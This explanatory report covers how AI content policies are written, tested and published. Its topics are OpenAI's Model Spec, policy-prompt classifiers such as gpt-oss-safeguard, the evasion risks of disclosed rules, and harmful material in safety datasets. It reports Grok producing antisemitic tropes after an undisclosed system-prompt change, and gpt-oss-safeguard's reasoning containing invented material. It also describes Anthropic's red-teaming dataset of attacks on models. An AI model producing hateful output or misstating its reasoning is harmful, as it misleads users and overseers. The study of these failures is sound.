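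Anthropic's experiment had a small but traceable effect on its products. In March 2024 the company said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from this research, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026, after consulting outside experts, it published a much longer constitution. Participants' votes are harder to use directly in a long document than in a list of principles, because the document depends on many connected explanations.

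### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired most of its detailed guidance on style so that models would adapt to each person's preferences. OpenAI kept some stronger defaults, such as approaching questions objectively, and added guidance on using context from earlier conversations.

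There is no good evidence that a panel shaped this revision. The technical reason OpenAI gives in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* is that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's summary of the changes mentions neither a panel nor a consultation. A panel may still have had some influence. In March 2026, OpenAI said that many changes since the first version had come from public feedback, including forms, published criticism and "democratic inputs", but that general statement doesn't identify the changes.

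According to the same account, anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. The public can supply reasons for a change but has no vote on it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the public where they disagree with the new version's balance. Respondents will be self-selected, unlike the 2025 panel, and will be commenting on rules already in force.

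Outsiders could at least see what had changed, because OpenAI publishes the full text of the Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them broadly similar, with the same red-line principles. But the new version omitted the sections "Love humanity" and "Be curious", and Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI was wrong to treat these as matters of style. A panel could have helped, since ordinary users are well placed to judge whether they would miss these qualities in a model's answers.

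Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. If so, the 2025 study would be harder to repeat, because a ranker relies more on its own training where the Spec gives less detail, and its agreement with a panel is then weaker evidence about the text.

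## What changes when outsiders can run and edit a policy themselves?

The people on OpenAI's panel ranked answers, but only OpenAI could change the Spec's wording and see the effect. With a policy prompt and a model that can apply it, outsiders can change a sentence, rerun the same test items and see within minutes which labels are different.

A conventional classifier doesn't let outsiders run and edit a policy themselves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers train such a classifier on thousands of labelled examples without giving it the policy, and it infers the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. To add an exception for quotations, a company would have to find quotations among the examples, relabel them and retrain the classifier.

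With a policy prompt, the model receives the written policy as part of its input. *Toward Community-Governed Safety*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes the usual arrangement. The developer puts the policy in the system message, which holds the model's instructions, and the item to be labelled in the user message. The model applies the policy to the item and returns a label, with its reasoning if the developer wants it.

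### A reworded exception

Suppose a forum tells its model to label a post hateful if it makes a derogatory generalisation about a nationality. The policy has one exception, for posts that quote such a remark to criticise or discuss it. Users complain that the forum removes harmless family memories, so a volunteer proposes widening the exception to any post that reports what somebody else said. The volunteer tries both versions of the policy on four posts.

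| Post | Label the forum wants | Old exception | New exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Northlanders are too lazy to hold down a job" | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful |
| "The minister called Northlanders lazy, which is nonsense" | Not hateful | Not hateful | Not hateful |
| "My grandfather used to say that Northlanders are lazy" | Not hateful | Hateful (wrong) | Not hateful |
| "Everyone says Northlanders are lazy, and everyone is right" | Hateful | Hateful | Not hateful (wrong) |

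The new wording corrects a false positive and creates a false negative. Both versions get three posts out of four right, so a volunteer who looked only at the score would think the edit had no effect.

A third version could exclude reports that the post's writer agrees with, which would get all four posts right. But the volunteer would have written it while looking at those posts. It doesn't settle how to treat "My grandfather used to say that Northlanders are lazy, and he was a wise man", which praises the speaker without quite endorsing the remark. To find out whether the rule has improved, the volunteer needs to test it on posts that weren't used to write it.

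### gpt-oss-safeguard

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model for applying policy prompts to text. Anyone can download it, change it and use it commercially. It comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to its model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger one fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip.

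The model is an open version of Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI built for its own products. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner to label items under written policies, rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. *CoPE* (2025) describes another way to make a model depend on the policy text. Its developers turned each policy into about 15 to 25 variations, some differing only in a detail such as whether a hate-speech rule protected a particular group. They labelled the same items under each variation. Because a post could be hateful in one training example and acceptable in another, the model could not succeed by memorising posts.

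OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once, and counted a result as correct only if the model assigned the right label under every policy. OpenAI (2025) reports the scores in *Performance and baseline evaluations*.

| Model | Items with every label right |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
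| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (original model) | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (original model) | 32.1% |

These scores are low partly because the test is strict. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right on 47% of items. OpenAI did not report how many policies it used, so readers can't work out the accuracy on a single one. It also did not report the number of test items, so readers can't tell whether the smaller model's 0.4-point lead over gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, could be due to chance. The improvement over the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI trained further to make gpt-oss-safeguard is much clearer, at 11 to 14 points.

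Safety Reasoner scored about six points higher than the best model OpenAI released. An outsider who runs a policy on gpt-oss-safeguard therefore learns how that model applies it, which may differ from how OpenAI applies it in ChatGPT.

On ToxicChat, the two released models had F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9%, compared with 81.3% for Safety Reasoner. OpenAI used its internal policies for the test on its 2022 dataset, including one it had adapted to allow for later changes. Outsiders have the model and the 1,680 items but not those policies, so they can't repeat the test exactly.

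### Cost, and when a trained classifier is better

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. A policy prompt is more useful when a harm is new or changing, or when a developer has few examples. A small forum that wants to ban posts about cheating in a game is unlikely to have 10,000 labelled posts, but a moderator can write a page of rules in an afternoon.

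The other drawback is cost. Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text averaging roughly three-quarters of a word. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of moderation systems, lists the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard at $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free. The model processes the whole policy for every item, so longer policies cost more. The table assumes 100-token comments, 300 tokens of output per comment and no discount for repeated text.

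| Policy | Cost of 1,000 comments | Cost of a million comments |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 words, like Bluesky's | $0.38 | About $380 |
| 26,000 words, like Meta's | $2.55 | About $2,500 |

At these prices, a critic can easily afford to test ten versions of a rule on 1,000 comments. Running Meta's policy on every post would not be reasonable for a platform with a billion posts a day, because it would cost about $2.5 million a day.

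OpenAI has the same problem. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it uses small, fast classifiers to find content that might matter and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. In some recent launches, safety reasoning still used as much as 16% of total computing power. This arrangement matters to critics because even the best-written policy has no effect on posts that the first classifiers don't pass on.

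Newer models may reduce the cost. In May 2026, ROOST, a non-profit that develops open safety tools, welcomed CoPE-B-A4B to its collection. ROOST describes the model as fast and cheap to run at scale, even with long policies, whereas reasoning models write hundreds of tokens before each decision. Another model in the collection, PolicyLM, has only 1.7 billion parameters, so it can run on modest hardware, and it scores several categories in one pass.

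### Does the model apply the edited rule?

The example of the four posts assumed that the model would apply each exception as written. If the model relies instead on what it learned about hate speech in training, editing the policy may change little. In an experiment on Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that 95% to 96% of two models' decisions on random posts stayed the same as the policy became more detailed. Most random posts are harmless under any version of the policy, so most decisions would be expected to stay the same even if the models followed each edit. A critic should therefore test an edit on borderline posts.

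Deleting a rule is a more direct test. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took items that broke a rule and removed only that rule from the policy, so that the correct label became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply custom policies, switched in only 36%. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers reordered the rules, which should make no difference. They did not run these tests on gpt-oss-safeguard, but anyone could, because the model is public.

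Getting a model to apply a new ban may be harder than getting it to stop applying an old one. In tests of models that classify text and images, *SingGuard* (2026) reports that the general model Qwen3-VL-8B was right 94% of the time on content that was safe under both its usual standards and the policy supplied, 74% when the policy newly allowed something usually considered unsafe, and 38% when the policy newly forbade something usually considered safe. The best version of SingGuard, a model trained for changing policies, reached 57% on new bans. The forum that wants to ban talk of cheating would face this problem, since few models already treat such talk as harmful.

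Exceptions cause further trouble. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models AI-written conversations and policies of about 20 rules each, and asked which rules each conversation broke. At the easiest level, the models could judge each rule by itself. The next level added exceptions and conditions that could reverse a result. The hardest level expressed the policy in invented terms, so familiarity with ordinary safety rules would not help. A model scored only if it identified every broken rule and no others.

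| Level | GPT-5.5, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Invented terms | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

The 2.0% suggests that a critic who edits an exception in a long policy can't count on the model to apply it. The figure doesn't mean that gpt-oss-safeguard missed nearly every harmful conversation, because a model could detect the harm and still name one rule too many. Asking about one rule at a time helped a great deal, but it is much less convenient because it means running the model about 20 times for each conversation.

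gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can help a critic see why an edit failed, and OpenAI presents it as a way to debug policies. It isn't a reliable record, though. The technical report warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. If the reasoning cites the exception for quotations, the critic should still delete the exception and check whether the label changes.

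### The teen-safety policies

gpt-oss-safeguard came without the rules that OpenAI uses. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presented this as an advantage, since organisations could "bring your own policy" and would not have to adopt OpenAI's standards. But outsiders had a tool for testing rules and no OpenAI rules to test with it.

That changed somewhat on 24 March 2026, when OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of policy prompts for products that teenagers use. They cover six areas:

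- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

Two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, advised OpenAI on what to cover, how to structure the prompts and which borderline cases to consider. Common Sense Media is an American non-profit that reviews media for families, and everyone.ai studies how AI affects children. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that developers had often been "starting from scratch" and that the policies set a "meaningful safety floor".

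The release makes it unusually easy for critics to test changes to a policy. According to OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, the guide that accompanies the files, each policy comes with its own set of test items, and developers should run them before adopting an edited version. A youth worker who thinks the rule on body ideals wrongly catches recovery stories can change a line, run the test and show OpenAI the result, which is far more specific than a comment on a consultation form. But the test items reflect OpenAI's view of the right answers, so someone who disagrees with that view also needs to bring other items.

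OpenAI invited people to send changes and additional policies through the ROOST Model Community, which shares its work on the code-hosting site GitHub. ROOST set up the community to connect people who use open safety models with the companies that make them, and holds office hours every two weeks. OpenAI helped found ROOST, so the community isn't an independent critic of OpenAI's policies.

There is little evidence so far that outsiders have changed the text. An account named ludovic-openai announced the release in a discussion thread, *OpenAI's Teen Safety Policy Pack*. The thread had no replies two days later, but that is too soon to mean much. ROOST had announced a series of new models and tools by November 2026, but none of its headlines mentioned a revision of the teen policies. Small edits seldom get a headline, so there may have been some.

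The clearest contribution came from one of the advisers, Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientist at everyone.ai. She said the organisation had written its own policy, inspired partly by OpenAI's, on risks such as a teenager relying too much on a chatbot. OpenAI's six areas mostly cover types of content, and a chatbot could encourage dependence without producing anything they forbid.

Most of the other public work concerns how to use the model. *Customising safety policies of gpt-oss-safeguard*, by the IBM researcher Gajcin, proposes a method for revising policies. Software first breaks a policy into simple rules, which a person then uses to add conditions, definitions or examples. Gajcin reported higher accuracy on a test set. When the post was archived, it had one comment, containing two questions, and one reply.

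A one-day hackathon in San Francisco in December 2025 drew more interest, with 75 participants and a separate track for developing policies. Chang, Jernite and Shen describe five of the projects in *Open Collaboration in Action*. One checked which controversial statements gpt-oss-safeguard rated "good" when it had no policy, a sensible way to find the defaults that a written rule would have to override. Another tested policies in languages other than English for humanitarian work. None of the five proposed a change to an OpenAI rule, but OpenAI had not yet published the teen policies.

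By then people were downloading gpt-oss-safeguard more than 40,000 times a month. Even if many of these downloads were automatic, far more people seem to use the model than discuss it in public. One likely reason is that a developer who dislikes a rule can change it in their own copy. This helps their users, but OpenAI may never hear about the problem, and the next developer will find the same fault in the original.

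An accepted edit would not necessarily affect ChatGPT either. OpenAI says the teen policies draw on its experience but "do not reflect the full extent" of its internal policies or safeguards, so a critic who finds a gap in the roleplay rule can't tell whether OpenAI's own products have the same gap. OpenAI has also committed to using feedback in future releases of the gpt-oss-safeguard model, but that commitment doesn't cover the rules for ChatGPT.

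### Grok's published instructions

A published policy can go out of date within hours, because a company can change the prompt it uses in production as easily as a critic can change a copy. OpenAI says it often launches a new model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks, which takes less time than retraining a classifier.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows what can go wrong. In May 2025 it began publishing the system prompts of its chatbot, Grok, for public review. These prompts are instructions for how Grok answers, not rules for labelling content, but they work similarly because the model reads them each time and one new sentence can change its behaviour.

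On 7 July, xAI changed the instructions. The new version told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect views that it could substantiate. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the next day that users had noticed a shift. Grok had told one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the AI education non-profit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new wording. Because critics could read the instructions, they could object to a specific sentence within a day.

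The same week, Grok began producing antisemitic tropes. xAI blamed a line in the system prompt about being "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison (2025) noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line did not appear anywhere in xAI's published prompt history.

The omission may not have been deliberate. Somebody may have forgotten to upload a version, since xAI updated the public files by hand, or the line may have been in a part of the system that the files did not cover. Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. This would prevent missed uploads, but it would not stop a company from adding instructions somewhere else.

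Asking the chatbot for its instructions is a poor way to check them. A user of Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, reported that it refused to show its system prompt, apparently on purpose. Willison later added that the refusal might be a display fault. The model did show a prompt to another user, but Willison said it might have found the ordinary Grok's prompt by searching the web. He concluded that outsiders could not tell what had happened.

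If the company allows it, outsiders can also run the published prompt on the same model and compare the answers with the live product's. A difference would show that something was missing, but matching answers would not prove that the texts were the same. For instance, the forum's two exceptions produce different labels only for posts that report somebody else's words, so testing on posts without quotations would not reveal the difference.

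Better proof would require access to the running system. An auditor could copy the instructions in use on unannounced days and compare them with the published files. The company could also record which version produced each answer, so that anyone investigating a harmful reply would know which text to read. xAI's published files had no such check, and outsiders learned of the missing line because xAI itself quoted it.

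## Does publishing a rule make it easier to evade?

With a policy prompt, either a critic or someone trying to keep a forbidden post online can change a few words in a post, run the model again and see whether the label changes. Badiei and colleagues report that companies kept their rules secret partly to avoid teaching people how to evade them. The risk of publishing depends on which details a company reveals and how much evaders could have worked out without them.

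### Rules, examples and thresholds

A company can disclose a rule, the examples that mark its boundary, or the threshold at which a classifier acts. The table illustrates these with the forum that bans derogatory generalisations about a nationality.

| Disclosed | What an ordinary user learns | What an evader learns |
|---|---|---|
| The rule: no derogatory generalisations about a nationality | Not to call Northlanders lazy | Little, because removals already make the ban obvious |
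| A boundary example: users may quote an insult in order to criticise it | That news and discussion are safe | Which excuse to imitate |
| The threshold: the forum removes posts that score 0.7 or more | Almost nothing | How far to change a post, if the evader can also see its score |

The decision whether to publish is hardest for boundary examples, because critics and evaders both need them. A threshold is easier to withhold, because a critic can dispute a rule's wording without knowing the threshold. But anyone who can post can learn roughly where the threshold lies by trial and error.

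People who learn a rule may obey it or evade it. One user might drop the remark about Northlanders and criticise a particular minister instead, which is real compliance. Another might add "everyone says" to the same insult to fit a badly worded exception. Critics can find that loophole too, and the forum can close it by rewording the rule. A third might disguise the insult so that the classifier misses it. That post still breaks the rule, and only better detection will help. The forum would remove fewer posts in all three cases, so it can't tell from a fall in removals which has happened.

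### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study this kind of gaming as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between two players. One publishes a classifier, and the other sees it and decides whether to alter an input to get a better result. For example, if a school favours children from homes with many books because those children tend to do well, parents who find out can buy books that nobody will read.

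For a platform, suppose that a classifier scores posts from 0 to 1, that posts are harmful if they start at 0.7 or more, and that the platform removes everything at or above that line. Keeping a post up is worth 1 to its author, and editing costs 5 for each unit by which it lowers the score. The author of a post with score *s* above the line will edit it if

5 × (*s* − 0.7) < 1

which is true up to a score of 0.9. A post at 0.8 has to lose slightly more than 0.1, at a cost of about 0.5, so editing pays. At 0.95 the edit would cost about 1.25, and the author gives up.

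The platform can respond by lowering the line to 0.5. Editing is then worthwhile only for posts that start below 0.7, so the harmful ones are removed. (Real authors differ in how much they will spend, so a few harmful posts would still get through.) But the author of a harmless post at 0.6, which was safe before, must now spend 0.5 on editing or lose the post. If scores are evenly spread, harmless posts with this problem make up a fifth of all posts. Hardt and colleagues judge a classifier by whether its final decision fits the original post. The lower line is perfect by that measure because what honest authors spend on editing isn't counted.

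This calculation is easy because there is one score and one price. For editing costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that even finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. They also tried their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Some edits hurt a spammer more than others. Removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the purpose of the message. A classifier that took these differences into account beat a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little, although the researchers modelled the gaming rather than observing it. A platform has less to fear from publication if its classifier relies on features like that link.

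Hardt and colleagues assume that an edit leaves the harm in place. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, instead treat an edit as beneficial if it brings a forbidden post within the guidelines. They worry more about people who exaggerate to join a harmful trend. If a trend would tempt someone to push a post's score from 0.6 to 0.8, that person will stop just short of a known line at 0.7, which halves the exaggeration. A line restrains the most people where many posts lie close to it, but a line there also removes more speech than one further out. Ahmadi and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data.

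Either assumption can be right, depending on the edit. If the user deleted an insult from the post that scored 0.8, the platform got what it wanted. If the user disguised the insult, the classifier failed, yet the new score could be the same in both cases.

### When hiding the classifier raises the error

Hardt and colleagues called secrecy "not a robust solution", because a classifier may leak and outsiders can often learn it from its decisions. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when users game a classifier they have to guess. They define the "price of opacity" as the error rate when users guess the classifier minus the error rate when they know it, so a positive value means that secrecy increases errors.

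For example, suppose the classifier on the platform with the scores is hidden, users guess its cutoff 0.05 too high, and scores are evenly spread.

| Actual line | Line users believe in | What happens | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 (published) | Authors edit harmful posts between 0.7 and 0.9, which then stay up | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.75 (guessed) | Authors edit too little, so every harmful post comes down | 0% |
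| 0.5 | 0.5 (published) | Authors edit harmless posts enough, and harmful posts come down | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 (guessed) | Authors edit too little, so harmless posts between 0.5 and 0.7 come down | 20% |

Secrecy helps the platform that has made no allowance for gaming, where the price of opacity is −20 percentage points, but hurts the one that lowered its line and relied on honest authors to edit their posts. In the last row, users are wrong about only the 5% of scores between 0.5 and 0.55. But authors who edit aim for the highest score they think is safe, which falls in that band, so the mistake affects 20% of posts.

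Ghalme and colleagues prove that small misunderstandings can grow in this way, and they give a condition under which secrecy must increase the classifier's error. In experiments on synthetic data and real loan requests, the increase could be quite large. Secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who could learn from fewer other people's results. By the same reasoning, a spammer with a thousand accounts would learn a platform's hidden rule much sooner than somebody who posts once a month.

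The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that users know how hard it is to change their inputs, and that they estimate the hidden classifier from a sample of its past decisions. It also assumes that the company designs the classifier for users who know it exactly. If the company could predict the errors in users' estimates, it could adapt the classifier to them. Finally, the result assumes that users try to game the classifier whether or not the company publishes it. This is the most doubtful assumption for content policy, because a company that keeps its rules secret presumably hopes that many people won't try. Even under these assumptions, Ghalme and colleagues found cases in which keeping the classifier secret reduced its errors.

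A company that changes its classifier often may make more mistakes by hiding it. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models users who can't see the current version and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, much as university applicants prepare for last year's cut-off. Each version counts γ times as much as the one after it. With the least favourable sequence of users, secrecy multiplies the company's mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9, or in other cases by the number of different inputs that users could edit into the same form. Both figures assume that the company learns the right answer after every decision, which a platform rarely does.

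### A test of disclosure in Kenya

Only a field experiment can show how much people act on a formula once they have it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, ran one in Kenya, with an app that recorded how people used their phones. It studied digital credit, in which lenders calculate a credit score from phone data. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports 1,557 participants.

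The app offered people up to 1,000 shillings a week if it classified them as, for example, high earners. One group was told only which characteristic the app was predicting. The other also received the formula in plain language, such as a certain payment for every ten calls, and sliders for trying out different numbers. Björkegren and colleagues explain in an online appendix from August 2026 that once people had seen the formula for a characteristic, they never received a challenge for that characteristic without it.

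Publishing the formula reduced the performance of standard decision rules by 23%. The researchers also built rules that gave less weight to behaviour that is easy to fake, such as sending text messages, and publishing those reduced performance by 9.3%. Both estimates are imprecise. The standard error of the second is 4.2 points, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 18%.

The group without the formula still knew what the app rewarded, much as a user may know a platform's rule but not its classifier. The experiment therefore measured the loss from disclosing the detector to people who already knew the aim. It didn't estimate the loss from publishing a rule alone, which would presumably be smaller. It also concerned phone habits and small rewards, such as 1,000 shillings, and a propagandist may try harder than its participants did.

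### Displayed rules and explained removals

Experiments on social platforms have mostly tested whether people behave better when they see the rules. Matias's *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* describes a 2016 experiment in Reddit's science community, which had 13.5 million subscribers. Some of the 2,190 discussions, chosen at random, displayed an announcement of the rules. According to the study's abstract, which NEWS.am reprinted, the announcement raised newcomers' compliance by more than 8 percentage points and their participation by 70% on average.

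This is good evidence that many newcomers break rules because they don't know them, but it doesn't necessarily mean less work for moderators. For example, if compliance had risen from 80% to 88% while the number of comments from newcomers rose from 100 to 170, there would still have been about 20 violations. Reminders of this kind also mention who enforces the rules and how, according to *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions*, so fear of removal may explain part of the effect.

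More general appeals have done less well. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 people an imitation social media feed with messages that, for example, reminded them of social norms or encouraged them to calm down. None of the seven kinds of message significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. The difference may arise because participants had little reason to care about an imitation feed, or because people need to be told the rules of the particular place where they are posting.

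Explaining a rule after a removal also seems to help. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied such explanations on Reddit in 2019, and *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) summarises their finding as a lower likelihood of later violations. Part of any improvement may come from the removal itself, though. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) found that people in Reddit's debating community ChangeMyView broke fewer rules after losing a comment, at least in the short term.

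Fewer later removals could also mean that people have learned to avoid detection. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who, Why, and How* that earlier research on explanations did not settle whether this was happening. Their own study of 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 can't settle it either, because people who successfully evade detection also count as compliant. The study defines compliant users as those who neither cut back sharply on posting nor have an unusually high share of later posts moderated.

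They also found that more elaborate explanations reduced resistance in routine cases but could backfire after serious violations. Perhaps people who commit serious violations use the extra detail differently, but the study was observational, and only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and circumstances they tested remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

### Telling users before they post

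An experiment with Post Guidance, a Reddit tool that checks posts as users write them, comes closer to measuring evasion. Volunteer moderators set the conditions, such as requiring a title to end with a question mark. If a draft fails one, the tool shows a message or blocks submission. Users therefore learn how the filter reacts to their exact words, which is more than they would learn from a published rule.

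In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) randomly gave the Post Guidance tool to half of 97,616 users in 33 communities and followed each user for 28 days.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 48,793 | 48,823 |
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that moderation left up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

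With the tool, people submitted fewer posts, but more of them stayed up. Other users reported posts 9.4% less often. Removals by AutoModerator, Reddit's automatic filter, fell by 34.9%, partly because the tool had already stopped posts that the filter would have caught. Removals by human moderators rose by 2.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Among people who did submit something, however, human moderators removed 17.7% more with the tool than without it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some users changed their wording just enough to pass the automatic check, leaving moderators to find the violation. That is plausible, but the tool also changed who submitted a post, which could affect removals. Those who did submit posted or commented on 29.5% more days than their counterparts without the tool, and more activity would lead to more removals even without evasion.

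Horta Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish people who break rules out of ignorance from those who break them knowingly. Guidance shown while someone writes a post helps the first group but may also help the second evade a filter. They suggest using this guidance to teach people who want to follow the rules, and keeping conditions aimed at spam in AutoModerator, which acts only after someone has posted. A platform could similarly publish its rules and examples but keep the details of spam detection private.

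### Determined evaders

A newcomer to a science forum usually wants a conversation and gains little from breaking the rules. Determined evaders gain more and can spread the effort over many attempts. In the earlier example, keeping a post up was worth 1. A fraudster for whom it is worth 3 would edit every harmful post, because lowering even the worst possible score from 1 to 0.7 takes effort equivalent to only about 1.5. Software that makes rewriting easier would similarly make editing worthwhile for people with less at stake.

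Average results can hide an increase in violations by determined users. Suppose that 990 ordinary users commit 100 violations a month and ten determined users commit 20. If displaying the rules halves violations by the ordinary users and doubles those by the determined ones, the total falls from 120 to 90. The experiment would look like a success, even though violations had doubled among the people who may do the most harm.

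Determined evaders also need a published rulebook least, since they can learn from which of their posts are removed. Publication probably makes the most difference to people who would read a rule to get around it but wouldn't bother to experiment, and nobody seems to have counted how many of them there are.

Facebook made its decision in 2018 without publishing any such figure. Tracy reports in *Facebook publishes full internal guidelines on violence, hate speech, and nudity* that Bickert told journalists she feared terrorist or hate groups could use the rulebook to avoid detection, but thought transparency outweighed the risk. She expected Facebook to learn from the feedback. The company knew more about evaders than outsiders did, so her judgement deserves some weight, though Facebook also badly needed to look open that spring. Its parent company still publishes its rules, which suggests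 that any resulting evasion was tolerable, but withdrawing them would probably have caused a scandal.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how publishing a content rule, by itself, affects evasion. The recent work on hidden classifiers by Shao and colleagues is theoretical, and the Kenyan experiment tested a formula for rewards. The effect is hard to measure partly because successful evasion leaves no moderation record. If a platform removes fewer posts after publishing a rule, it has to label a random sample of the posts that stayed up to find out whether people are obeying the rule or hiding their violations better.

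## What harm can published harmful material do?

Knowing a rule may help someone evade it, but the text of the rule seldom hurts anyone. Safety datasets, however, contain the insults, threats or photographs that a rule forbids. They can harm people who interact with a system trained on them, people who appear in them, and people who read or store them. Publication can also make the data useless for testing.

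### Anthropic's release of 38,961 attacks

In August 2022 Anthropic published 38,961 attempts to make its language models misbehave, a practice called red teaming. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 American crowdworkers to get "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" out of the models, as they describe in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Each transcript comes with the attacker's plan, the attacker's rating of how well it worked, and an automatic score for how harmless the model's answers were. Reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 by topic. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common topics, while child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were rarer.

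Ganguli and colleagues published their arguments for and against releasing their dataset. In favour, they thought that sharing failures openly would help the field fix them, and that others could use the data to build classifiers or study automated attacks. Researchers had made good use of an earlier public set of about 5,000 conversations, and the new one was larger and covered more capable models. Few others could afford to collect it. The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing brought the total to at least ten times that.

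Anthropic's researchers noted several reasons not to release the data. Somebody could use it to train a deliberately harmful model or to find weaknesses in products already in use. It might upset readers, and it might contain personal information that the researchers' filter had missed. They also admitted that they worried about publicity, since people could pick out the nastiest examples to embarrass the company.

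They reviewed a sample of the data and consulted academics and representatives of three companies that deployed language models, who generally favoured release. They then decided that the benefit to research outweighed the potential harm, without quantifying either. They acknowledged that they had made the decision "in a vacuum" and had probably missed the views of other disciplines and the public. Academics and AI companies had an obvious use for the data, and people from the groups it insults might have judged its release differently.

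Anyone can download the files without conditions. Anthropic said it would host the dataset but not maintain it.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is the best-known case of unlawful material in a public dataset, though it is not a safety dataset. It is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with accompanying text. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The non-profit LAION had filtered the links for illegal content before publishing them.

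Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023) reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. His team at Stanford compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, then used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates. The researchers did not look at the images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. A Canadian child-protection charity confirmed matches where it could.

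LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had heard about the finding from a journalist only a day before the report appeared, and said researchers should warn a publisher first. That is a fair point, because anyone with a copy could have followed the links in the meantime. But according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats as early as 2021 that the dataset might contain such material.

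Eight months later, LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, for users who state their affiliation and accept conditions. It had checked the links against about 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian charity and the British Internet Watch Foundation, and others from Thiel. The main figures count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 3,226 | Suspected instances in the Stanford study |
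| 1,008 | Those that outside bodies validated |
| 2,236 | Links that LAION removed because they matched a fingerprint, including the 1,008 |
| About 65 million | Links that LAION removed because an automatic filter and a keyword list both marked them as suspicious |

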